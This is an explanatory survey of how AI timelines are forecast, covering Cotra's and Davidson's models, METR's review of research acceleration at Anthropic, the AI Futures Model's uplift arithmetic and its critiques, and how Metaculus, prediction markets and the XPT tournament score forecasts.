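Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, objected in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that brains and evolution use computation so differently from computer programs that these totals are almost useless for estimating what an AI needs. Holden Karnofsky, then one of the foundation's chief executives, replied that the anchors were useful for bounding the date, not for pinpointing it. He drew on Cotra's report and other evidence to estimate a more than 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036. This was precise enough for the foundation, because a one-in-ten chance of something that important can justify large grants.

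In 2022, Cotra moved her median to about 2040, partly because she had come to think that AI able to automate AI research would be enough, since it could quickly develop whatever was missing. In her forecasts for 2026, she gave a 10% chance that by the end of the year the leading AI company could dismiss all its technical staff and slow down by less than a quarter. She gave a 5% chance to AI that outperforms the world's top expert in every field. She has since joined METR, and after its November report on Anthropic she said the company appeared to have crossed its acceleration threshold.

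Tom Davidson's report for the foundation, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to being able to automate all of them. In his model, automating each task helps produce better chips and software, which bring the next tasks within reach sooner. He gave about a 50% chance that the transition would take under three years, 25% under one year, and 10% under three months. The length matters to a grantmaker because a slow takeoff would give governments time to react to visible changes, while preparations for a fast one would need funding beforehand.

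Davidson later focused on software alone. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), he and Tom Houlden gave about a 60% chance that, once AI had fully automated AI research, more than three years' progress would happen in under a year. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues also used a newer toy model of Davidson's, in which the acceleration leads to superintelligence in about a year if better software alone can sustain it.

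Open Philanthropy had no AI product to sell, but people worried about AI were more likely to work there, and some of the experts who could review its reports depended on its grants. It tried to correct for this by publishing its models and paying for arguments against its views. In its 2023 essay contest on AI, it gave one of the top prizes to three economists who argued that low interest rates showed investors did not expect transformative AI soon.

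### Trends, indexes and dates

Epoch AI mostly projects measurable quantities. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), it examined supplies of electricity, chips and training data, and concluded that a training run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's would probably be feasible by 2030. It also publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. When Cotra made her forecasts for 2026, the index covered 37 benchmarks, and the best score was 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year. She forecast 169, almost exactly what another year of that trend would produce.

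It is hard to tell when such a trend has changed. If companies start releasing models more often, the record rises in smaller, more frequent steps, which can look like faster progress. To guard against this, Epoch AI prepares the data in four ways, one of which is to draw a straight line between successive records. It then fits eight curves to each version.

A total's growth rate can also rise without any of its parts growing faster than before. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd gives the example of revenue. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total grew, the combined growth rate rose towards tenfold, although each company had kept roughly to its own trend.

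Some bolder forecasts extrapolate METR's time horizon. In its original paper, METR projected a horizon of one working month between late 2028 and early 2031. The essay *METR Time Horizons* predicted that the horizon's growth, which had recently sped up, would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. Even so, its median forecast for AGI was only three years away.

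In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares such projections with data from inside companies. Between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario implied. Naam argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks because a computer can grade them. His evidence comes mainly from OpenAI and Google. Anthropic had not released comparable data, so his evidence can't establish whether Anthropic was speeding up.

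Of these groups, the AI Futures Project does the most to turn measurements into dates. Besides its main model, Lifland and colleagues used several simpler extrapolations to forecast when the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research taste gave July or September 2027. Extending the share of tasks that Anthropic had automated gave late 2027, and extending its employees' reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028. The main model, restricted to runs that matched METR's estimate for Anthropic, gave a median of February 2027. Most of these results are not independent, because they rely on what Anthropic measured or told METR. If Anthropic's figures are misleading, most of the dates will be wrong in the same direction.

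### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied Anthropic's research from inside the company. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The evaluators interviewed about 15 employees and examined training records, staff surveys, code output and benchmark scores for unreleased models. Anthropic also shared most of the other data they requested but withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

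In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the staff involved concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The conclusion covers "well-specified" tasks, which have clear criteria for success.

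The main public evidence was Anthropic's own version of the ECI, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval covers only statistical uncertainty within one method. With other reasonable methods, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). When METR included models from every developer, it got only 1.4. The difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

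METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI now caused about 80% of it, although other factors had probably mattered a lot in late 2025. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues also used that figure. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

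Employees' own estimates were far higher. Those using the strongest internal model thought on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, The Indian Express reports. METR had good reason to be cautious about such answers, because experienced programmers in its 2025 experiment believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Even if the twelvefold estimate were accurate, progress would not be twelve times as fast if people still had to wait for experiments. METR also found that AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though Anthropic's researchers described early signs that this was starting to happen.

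METR saw no convincing sign that algorithms, data or computing power would be a serious bottleneck to faster progress in the next 12 months. But the evaluators changed their minds several times as they learned more, and Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. That analysis is one of the parts of the report that forecasters most need to estimate when the Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive.

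Unlike outsiders, METR had access to scores for models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October but not released. Mowshowitz says that with public models alone, one could still argue that Anthropic's Mythos model was a single jump and not part of a lasting change in pace. Access also let METR look for causes and check the company's public statements against private ones. It had caught errors that way before. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but judged that Anthropic's evidence did not establish it.

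Outsiders can check much less. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that it had relied on redacted material, but it acknowledged that the public had to trust its judgement more than was ideal. Even the people who saw all the evidence disagreed about how to interpret it.

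Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and could show other companies how to go faster, increasing the danger METR was warning about. The argument is reasonable, but it would justify withholding almost any convincing evidence of acceleration. Confidential review by a second evaluator or a government body would address his concern by keeping the details from competitors. Mowshowitz backs a suggestion that Congress subpoena the full report.

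A researcher without access to a company's internal data has to work from the figures it chooses to release. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Research needs more than code, so the gain in research output must be smaller. In one common economic model, if coding and other work are equally important and the other work is unchanged, research output would rise by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. All of Kwa's models gave a factor of more than two. They assume that AI-written code is as good as the older code and no wordier, which an outsider can't verify. Some of his colleagues disagreed with him.

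### Are company forecasts marketing?

Critics suspect that AI companies predict astonishing progress because such predictions raise the companies' value. Anthropic had an obvious motive to do this in November 2026, when it was about to sell shares. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the prospectus as making AI that builds better AI the core of the business plan. Announcing that AI has begun to speed up research supports that plan, even when the announcement is worded as a warning.

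TechTrenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes the same charge about Anthropic's safety measures. On 30 November, 11 days after its shares began trading, the company announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Outsiders couldn't confirm the delay because they hadn't seen the original schedule. Anthropic's October prospectus had listed a delay of more than a month among the risks to investors. The shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, although index funds also had to buy them that day.

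The August risk report is hard to reconcile with simple hype. Anthropic described its acceleration more modestly in public than in private, and METR, which Anthropic did not pay, thought the public account understated it. Companies can also face legal penalties for false statements in a prospectus, so TechTrenches accepts that some delay probably took place.

A company can also benefit from reporting slow progress. As long as Anthropic reported a speed-up below two, it did not have to declare that it had met its threshold. A company that writes its own safety rules can also change them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic rewrote two thresholds in 2026. One of them, on weapons, had covered AI able to "significantly help" an attacker and now covers AI able to substitute for scarce experts. A company may therefore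 favour faster estimates when it addresses investors and slower ones when a faster estimate would bring new obligations. Its statements deserve most weight when they go against its interest at the time.

Forecasters who dismiss everything AI companies say as marketing can miss useful evidence. Mowshowitz argued on his blog, thezvi, that many people who shortened their timelines after METR's report should have done so months earlier, because OpenAI and Anthropic had already been describing the same acceleration.

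### Do safety groups select for short timelines?

A similar suspicion about safety organisations is that people join them because they already expect dangerous AI soon. Those who conclude that AGI is 50 years away may find other work, and donors and journalists may give more attention to a group that forecasts AGI in 2027. These effects could make the organisations' published forecasts earlier than those of equally informed people elsewhere, even if everyone is honest.

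The AI Futures Project also wants a pause, and a forecast of 2027 makes that policy more urgent. Its members would answer that the forecast came first and the policy followed from it. That may well be true, but readers can't check.

METR's report is evidence against the strongest version of the charge, because it surprised the people who should have found it easiest to believe. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. A group that wanted early dates would have assumed a large speed-up from the start. Their surprise doesn't rule out selection, however, since people whose dates are too early can still underestimate the speed-up in a particular year.

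Specialists who study AI full time have also disagreed widely. In a published discussion in November 2023, three of them gave median forecasts for when AI would be able to do 99% of fully remote jobs. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, said four years. Cotra, at Open Philanthropy, said 13, and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI said 40. These forecasts ranged from 2027 to the 2060s, so a reader's plans would have depended more on which specialist they believed than on any bias the three shared.

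## How a small team builds a timeline forecast

Specialists disagree by decades, so it helps when they publish their reasoning as a calculation that other people can rerun. The AI Futures Project does this with its AI Futures Model, which is on a website where visitors can replace the inputs with their own. Three of the project's members, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead, each enter their own numbers and then adjust the result by hand. The first milestone they forecast is the Automated Coder, an AI good enough to replace a company's human programmers.

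When it launched the model in December 2025, the AI Futures Project said that only some of the inputs came from data and that the rest were intuitive guesses.

### Effective compute

AI improves because developers use more computing power and because they find better methods. The team combines the two in a quantity called effective compute. This is the computing power a developer would need to match a given AI using only present-day training methods:

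effective compute = training compute × software efficiency

Thomas Kwa's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (METR, 2026) assumes that training compute is growing 2.6-fold a year and software efficiency fivefold. Together, these would make effective compute grow 13-fold a year.

Software efficiency is hard to measure because it requires a measure of capability. To say that new methods are five times as efficient, a researcher has to know that a small new model is as capable as a large old one. The team measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In August 2026, the best AI scored 161 points on the ECI, and the top score was rising by 15 points a year.

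The team then has to estimate how much effective compute it will take to produce an Automated Coder. Cotra based a similar estimate on the human brain. The AI Futures Project instead extends recent trends in what AI can do, and since August 2026 it has used three of them as anchors: time horizon, coding uplift and revenue.

### Three anchors

The December 2025 model used only METR's time horizon. The team worked out how the horizon had grown with effective compute, extended that trend to the horizon it thought an Automated Coder would have, and read off the effective compute at that point.

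Nobody knows what that horizon is. For the *AI 2027* forecasts, Lifland chose ten years of human work as the threshold for a similar milestone, and his co-forecaster Nikola Jurkovic chose a month and a half. The higher figure is 80 times the lower one, or 6.3 doublings, so at four months per doubling, that choice alone moves the date by about two years. In the first quarter of 2026, Kokotajlo cut his own threshold from three years to one. The AI Futures Project explained that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his estimated doubling time of four months, the cut brings the milestone forward by about six months.

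The team also has to decide whether each doubling will be easier than the last. Kokotajlo found in December 2025 that assuming equally hard doublings would push his forecast for the Automated Coder back five years, to 2034. According to METR, plausible values for this one input move the date from 2028 to 2049. Nobody can yet tell from the data which assumption is right, because a steady trend and a slowly accelerating one look much the same over a few years.

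Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Kokotajlo had wanted to use it from the start but lacked a reliable series of measurements. Although nobody measures it well, it is a better endpoint for the forecast than a time horizon, because an AI that can replace the coding staff should make coding many times faster.

For the third anchor, the team fits a curve relating the leading AI developer's yearly revenue to its ECI score. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points. The team then guesses what a company would earn when it first had an Automated Coder. Companies publish revenue figures, so they are easier to check than uplift, but revenue also depends on prices and on how many chips a company uses to serve customers. The team expects revenue growth to slow and uses a median of five- to sevenfold a year.

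Each author weights the anchors, and the team gives most weight to uplift. The forecast is a mixture of the anchors' results. If an author gave uplift 60%, for instance, 60% of the final probability would come from simulations that use it. A mixture preserves differences between the results. If one anchor pointed to 2027 and another to 2035, the forecast would have two peaks, and 2031 could be among the less likely years.

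In August 2026 Kokotajlo's three anchors produced nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. The three results are less independent than they appear, because he chose the inputs for all of them and they share the same forecasts of computing power and the same equations for AI's help with research. The team tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but acknowledged that its members might have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views. Lifland had already seen the output of a simple uplift model when he set his uplift inputs.

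### How AI speeds up its own development

AI that helps with research speeds up the development of the next AI. Extrapolating from past data misses most of this effect because AI helped very little in the past. The AI Futures Model has 33 inputs, many of which are used to model this feedback. Kwa's simpler version shows how the feedback works with only eight inputs.

Suppose AI can do a fraction f of research tasks almost instantly, so that people spend all their time on the rest. The work then gets done faster by a factor of

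1 ÷ (1 − f)

The labour factor is 2 if AI does half the tasks and 100 if it does 99% of them. But researchers also need compute for experiments, so Kwa raises the labour factor to a small power. With an exponent of 0.25, which is within his range, a hundredfold gain in labour increases research output only about threefold (100^0.25 ≈ 3.2).

The extra research improves software efficiency, with diminishing returns because easy discoveries come first. Better software increases effective compute, which increases f, and the cycle repeats. In Kwa's model, f follows an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% but never reaches it. His median date for 99% automation of AI research was 2032, and he thought any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalled or somebody deliberately slowed it.

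That result is some evidence that the AI Futures Project's conclusions don't depend on all 33 inputs. But Kwa built his model in about 15 hours and took many of his inputs from other timeline models and from asking around, so it is not an independent check. The AI Futures Model also differs from his in that AI eventually does every coding task and research taste is treated separately from coding.

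Forecasters disagree about how much faster AI improves when its developers work faster. In April 2026, Anthropic surveyed its technical staff about an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, and they reported that it made them about four times as productive on average. The company estimated that overall progress was still less than twice as fast as it would be without AI, and that reaching twice the speed would require making staff roughly 40 times as productive.

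In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt argued that far less would be enough. He assumes that about two-thirds of AI progress comes from better algorithms and one-third from larger training runs, and that algorithmic progress grows with the 0.55th power of researchers' speed. If X is the factor by which AI speeds up researchers, then

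overall progress = ⅔ × X^0.55 + ⅓

This reaches 2 when X is about 5.3. Greenblatt thought the AI Futures Project's model would require about 8. Different meanings of "productivity" may explain part of the gap between 5 and 40, but if Greenblatt is right, AI will substantially speed up its own development much earlier than Anthropic's estimate implies.

### Many runs, then a final adjustment

The team members don't know the right value for any of these inputs, so each gives a range. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws one value from every range, calculates when the milestone arrives, and repeats this thousands of times with new values. The median is the date by which half the runs have reached the milestone.

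The spread of dates covers uncertainty about the inputs but not the possibility that the equations are wrong or incomplete, so each author makes a final adjustment. In December 2025 Lifland moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. He also moved his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. In August 2026 Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was overconfident and cut it to 60%. He also cut the chance by 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

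### The uplift calculation of August 2026

The full model is too complicated to work through by hand, but *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* includes a version with three inputs. It tracks uplift minus 1, which is the part of the speed-up that AI contributes. A programmer without AI has an uplift of 1, so the contribution is zero. Kokotajlo's median inputs were:

- AI currently makes coding at AI companies 2 times as fast.
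- Uplift minus 1 doubles every 5 months.
- The Automated Coder arrives when coding is 20 times as fast.

Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 4.25 doublings

4.25 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

Counting from mid-August 2026, the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028. Here is the same calculation with one input changed at a time:

| Current uplift | Doubling time | Uplift at milestone | Wait | Date |
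|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 2x | **3.6 months** | 20x | 15 months | November 2027 |
| 2x | **8 months** | 20x | 34 months | June 2029 |
| 2x | 5 months | **10x** | 16 months | December 2027 |
| 2x | 5 months | **32x** | 25 months | September 2028 |
| **4x** | 5 months | 20x | 13 months | September 2027 |
| **1.5x** | 5 months | 20x | 26 months | October 2028 |
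| **1.04x** | 5 months | 20x | 44 months | April 2030 |

Within these ranges, the doubling time matters most unless current uplift is as low as 1.04x. The wait is proportional to the doubling time, so raising it from 3.6 to 8 months delays the milestone by 19 months. The choice of milestone matters less because uplift grows exponentially, so going from 10x to 20x takes only about five months. Current uplift has a modest effect unless it is close to 1. If AI were making coding only 4% faster, uplift minus 1 would have to double more than four times just to reach Kokotajlo's starting point.

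His lower bound of 1.04x comes from an experiment by METR (2026), a follow-up to the study in which AI had slowed programmers down. METR paid 57 experienced open-source developers to work on their own projects and randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. Ten of them had taken part in the earlier study, and with AI they took 18% less time, an uplift of about 1.2x. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, an uplift of 1.04x. Both confidence intervals included zero change.

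METR considers its result very weak evidence. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they withheld some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. Others refused to take part for the same reason, and one developer finished none of the tasks where METR had forbidden AI. All of this hides the cases where AI helps most, so the true uplift was probably higher. The experiment also began in August 2025 and did not study employees of AI companies.

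Anthropic's survey average of 4x is at the other end of the range. Greenblatt doubted that it described a real fourfold speed-up, partly because the company hadn't published the survey question. If someone would need four weeks to repeat last week's work without AI, she isn't necessarily four times as productive, because AI makes it worthwhile to do many small jobs she would otherwise have skipped. Greenblatt's low-confidence guess was about 1.55x for all work at AI companies and 1.75x for research engineering. By August he had privately given the team a figure of 1.7x for research labour as a whole. Kokotajlo's 2x reflects his judgement of how far to trust each of these sources.

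The doubling time also comes mainly from Anthropic's surveys. Reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so uplift minus 1 grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3. That is about 3.6 doublings, or one every two months. But Mythos Preview was well above Anthropic's long-term trend, and after correcting for that, the team estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Employees probably exaggerate how much AI helps them. The estimated growth rate can still be about right if they exaggerate by a similar amount each time, but if they exaggerate more with each new model, growth would look faster than it is.

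Kokotajlo then lengthened the doubling time to five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who both thought uplift was growing more slowly. The most important number in the calculation is therefore a compromise between a survey and two colleagues' impressions. Greenblatt's opinion also influenced the estimate of current uplift, so if he is wrong, both numbers will be off.

The milestone comes from the full AI Futures Model, in which an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 32x in the median case. The team lowered this to 20x because AI can complete some coding tasks, though less efficiently than people do. This input is theoretical, since no company has observed an uplift near 20x.

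### One model, three dates

Kokotajlo's final median was six months earlier than the simple calculation suggests. In the full model, the doubling time shrinks as AI takes over more coding and speeds up research. He also brought the result forward by a month because events seemed to be moving at about 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*, which would put the Automated Coder in mid-2027. His colleagues started from the same model and arrived at later dates:

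| Author | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

All three forecast the same event using the same equations and public evidence, and all assumed that AI would develop as fast as technically feasible. Their earliest and latest medians are 26 months apart because they chose different numbers, weighted the anchors differently and made different final adjustments.

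The three forecasts' 10th percentiles are only five months apart, while their 90th percentiles are 40 years apart. Anyone who accepts the recent trends has to give some probability to an early date, but the trends contain little information about what happens if they break. Any of the three forecasts can be used to plan for the early cases, but a reader who wants to know the chance of a long delay has to decide which author to believe.

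New evidence hasn't brought Kokotajlo and Lifland together. Their medians were a little over two years apart at the end of 2025, two years apart in April 2026 and 26 months apart in August. Both men moved earlier each time, by similar amounts. They apparently agree about how to respond to news and disagree about something the news hasn't tested. (The group moved its dates earlier again in November, after METR's report on Anthropic.)

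### The critique of the *AI 2027* model

The group's first timeline model, published with *AI 2027* in April 2025, forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive, a somewhat more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder. In June, a computational physicist who writes as titotal went through the model's code and published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*.

One objection was to the shape of a curve that the forecasters considered about 40% likely. It started with an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, which took 4.5 months to double, and each later doubling took 10% less time. The total time for all the doublings is

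4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

Infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in less than four years. The starting horizon doesn't affect this total, so, as titotal pointed out, one could start with an AI that can only do tasks lasting a nanosecond, require a horizon of a trillion years, and still get a superhuman coder before the end of 2029. The forecasters also treated the 10% as certain, although the result depended heavily on it.

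The team replied in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (December 2025) that an AI with a nanosecond horizon would be much earlier on the curve, where doublings take longer, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time. This makes the curve coherent, and it also confirms that the date of the infinite horizon depends entirely on the current doubling time and a guessed rate at which doublings get easier.

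The team expected the curve to bend upwards because an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. If developers can build such an AI with a finite amount of effective compute, the curve has to become vertical somewhere. An infinite horizon made little sense to titotal, because a person with unlimited time could accomplish almost anything. The team replied that the AI only has to succeed at whatever people can do. The team's argument makes an eventual upturn plausible, but it doesn't establish when the upturn will begin. Lifland guessed, from his own experience of programming, that it would begin at horizons of weeks to months.

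The model also fitted the past badly. When titotal ran it backwards to 2022, AI research came out at about 0.6 times the speed it would have had with no AI at all. The cause was a bug. For the halfway point between the current speed-up of 1.1x and the 8.5x expected at the milestone, the code took the geometric mean of the two:

√(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.06

Lifland had meant to do this with only the part that AI contributes, and then add 1:

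1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.87

The published model therefore had AI speeding up research far too early. Fixing this one bug made the median date nine months later. In August 2026, the team extrapolated the corrected quantity, uplift minus 1.

Another part of the model estimated when AI would match the best human on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. The simulation used a range of dates entered by each forecaster, not the curve fitted to RE-Bench scores that the write-up showed. For that curve, the forecasters had assumed that scores would level off well above the best human's. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data instead, the fitted curve had almost levelled off already. The team said that the curve had informed the forecasters' dates, agreed that the write-up was unclear, and dropped RE-Bench from its next model.

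The critique also showed six defensible fits to METR's data. With the team's two thresholds, these curves put the arrival of a superhuman coder anywhere from mid-2026 to never. The team agreed completely with this point, and also apologised for promoting a graph of AI progress that didn't come from the model and had its own bug.

Fixing the problems found by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, along with a few smaller ones, moved Lifland's median for the superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The team paid each critic $500 and described such corrections as normal in a young field. That description is fair, but the correction was as large as the disagreement between Kokotajlo and Lifland, and the forecast had already reached a very large audience.

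The new model of December 2025 gave a still later date. With Lifland's median inputs, it forecast a superhuman coder in December 2031, compared with January 2027 in the old model. About two years of this five-year delay came from a smaller effect of AI on research before the milestone, partly because the old model had neglected diminishing returns. Slower expected growth in computing power and staff added about a year, and so did counting the computing power that experiments need. Revised inputs added the last year, including about seven months because time horizons had grown more slowly than expected. Most of the change therefore came from rethinking the model, and little came from new evidence about AI.

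The team and titotal still disagree about what such a model is good for. In titotal's view, people should not base major life decisions on a model without strong theory or a good fit to data behind it. *The practical value of flawed models*, a response by another writer, praised the technical work but found titotal too confident about that conclusion. The team argues that the alternative to using such a model is relying on intuition alone. Lifland gives the example of somebody deciding whether to go to law school, who is betting on some date for AGI even if she refuses to name one.

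### Signs that a model only restates its author's view

One way to test how much a forecast depends on its data is to enter absurd values. If the model predicts a superhuman coder at about the same date even when current AI is given a time horizon of a nanosecond, the forecast barely depends on evidence about current AI. Another test is to remove a piece of data, as titotal in effect did with the RE-Bench curve. If the forecast doesn't change, that data serves only as an illustration.

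It also helps to check who measured the input that moves the date most. In the time-horizon version of the AI Futures Model, that input is how much easier each successive doubling gets, and nobody has measured it. The uplift version depends less on that guess, but its crucial number comes from Anthropic's surveys and the opinions of two colleagues.

Authors can also adjust their inputs until the answer looks right, often without noticing. They can guard against this by choosing the inputs before seeing the result. Lifland once estimated the difficulty of successive doublings without knowing what his answers would imply, and his estimates suggested that his curve was too steep at short horizons. He kept the curve because he couldn't find a better one that was equally simple, but the team disclosed in its reply that his own judgement didn't fully support it.

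There is reason to doubt a model that has never surprised its author, since it may only reflect what the author already believed. In December 2025, Kokotajlo's intuition was that the Automated Coder could not be more than five years away. The model gave later dates than he felt were right, and he mostly accepted them. This is good evidence that the model didn't just reflect his opinion, at least at that time.

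The usual way to guard against all these problems is to check a model against the past. Kwa considered doing this for his version but concluded that it probably wasn't feasible, because AI did very little AI research before 2025. Forecasters therefore have almost no history for testing the feedback from AI to its own development, even though this feedback has a large effect on the dates.

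## How platforms, markets and panels collect and score forecasts

A small team can write its own question, answer it and decide afterwards how well it did. On a platform or in a tournament, different people do these jobs. The organisers set the criteria for resolving the question in advance, many forecasters answer, and the accurate ones earn points or money when it resolves. This works well for a question about next year's AI models, but for one about AGI in 2050 the reward would come too late to motivate forecasters, so organisers have had to look for substitutes.

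### Metaculus

Any Metaculus member can propose a question. Moderators edit the wording and choose which questions to publish, limiting the number so that each gets enough attention. Once forecasting opens, staff try not to change the wording, because a change could hurt the scores of people who have already answered.

Members answer a yes-or-no question by moving a slider to a probability. For a date, they shape a curve over the possible years. They can combine up to five curves, so someone who expects AGI either very soon or after a long delay can enter a forecast with two peaks. Members can revise their forecasts until the question closes.

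The site combines members' latest forecasts into a community prediction by taking their weighted median, with more weight on newer forecasts. Suppose five members have put the chance of some AI milestone by 2030 at 20%, 25%, 30%, 50% and 60%, from the oldest forecast to the newest. The plain median is 30%. If their weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 (invented for this example), the total is 15. The three lowest forecasts have a combined weight of 6, less than half the total, and the fourth brings it to 10, so the weighted median is 50%.

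Recency matters on AI questions because a single report can make last month's forecasts obsolete. By default, a Metaculus forecast lapses after 10% of the question's lifetime unless the member confirms it, so on a question that stays open for 40 years, a forecast can stand for four years without being confirmed. *Kairosis*, a paper on combining forecasts, proposes a method that estimates when opinion last shifted and gives most weight to forecasts made since then. The method outperformed standard ones. If a surprising new model changed people's minds in November, it would quickly discount forecasts from October.

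Members can't see the community prediction when a question first opens, because a few early answers could sway everyone else. The prediction stays hidden longer on many tournament questions, since members could otherwise earn a decent score by copying it.

Only Metaculus's administrators can resolve a question. If they can't establish what happened, they resolve it as "ambiguous", as they did when nobody could show whether at least 100 Russian troops had entered Kyiv in 2022. If the facts are clear but the question was badly written, they annul it. Neither outcome affects anyone's score. Metaculus annulled a question about when a fusion reactor would reach "ignition" because researchers define the word in different ways, and a loosely worded question about AGI could easily be annulled for the same reason.

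Metaculus also annuls questions that have no workable way to resolve as "no". Suppose a question asked whether any company would secretly build an Automated Coder by 2028. A leak could prove that a company had done so, but nothing could prove that no company had. Experienced members would raise their forecasts just because the question could only resolve as "yes" or be annulled. Under Metaculus's policy, administrators should annul such a question even if the leak happens. For the questions it considers most important, Metaculus can name a person or group in advance to decide the outcome.

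### Kalshi, Polymarket and Manifold

Kalshi is an American exchange where people use dollars to trade contracts on events. Polymarket uses a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar, and Manifold uses play money.

Suppose a contract pays $1 if an AI reaches an 80% time horizon of eight hours before 2028, and it sells for 30 cents. A trader who thinks the chance is 40% can buy it and expect an average profit of 10 cents. Her buying pushes the price up, while a trader who thinks the chance is 20% can expect to profit by selling, which pushes it down. The price settles where the two sides balance. It can be read as a probability, but people who stake more money have more influence on it, whereas Metaculus gives no extra weight to a member who is very sure of her forecast.

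Many AI questions attract few traders. Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?* copies a question from LEAP, the expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The market apparently had five traders and 805 units of play money. Its prices implied a median between 20% and 25%, compared with 18% from LEAP's experts, but a single trader could have removed that difference in a minute. The 2027 version, *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*, apparently had 15. Real money alone doesn't solve this problem, because few people would spend a week studying a question to win $50.

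Traders also have to predict how whoever decides the outcome will interpret the question's wording. On Manifold, that is usually the person who created the market. Kalshi decides under its own published rules, and Polymarket sends disputes to a vote among holders of a separate cryptocurrency. In 2025, Polymarket's traders disagreed about whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had worn a suit. They would probably also disagree about whether an AI was "general". A price on such a question combines the chance of the event with the chance that the judges will recognise it.

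### The XPT's teams

People on a platform or market have a reason to keep good arguments to themselves, because sharing them helps competitors. The XPT, the 2022 tournament on existential risk, rewarded participants for sharing their arguments. According to Hadshar, its organisers considered both accuracy and persuasion, so a participant could gain by writing a rationale that improved other people's forecasts.

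The tournament lasted four months and had four stages. The 80 superforecasters and 89 experts first made forecasts alone. They then discussed them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, moved to mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. They could revise their forecasts throughout, and each team wrote a summary of its members' reasons, including where they disagreed. One team reported that a few members expected advanced AI within a decade because of the impressive models of the previous year or two, while others pointed out that people had been making optimistic predictions about AI for about 75 years.

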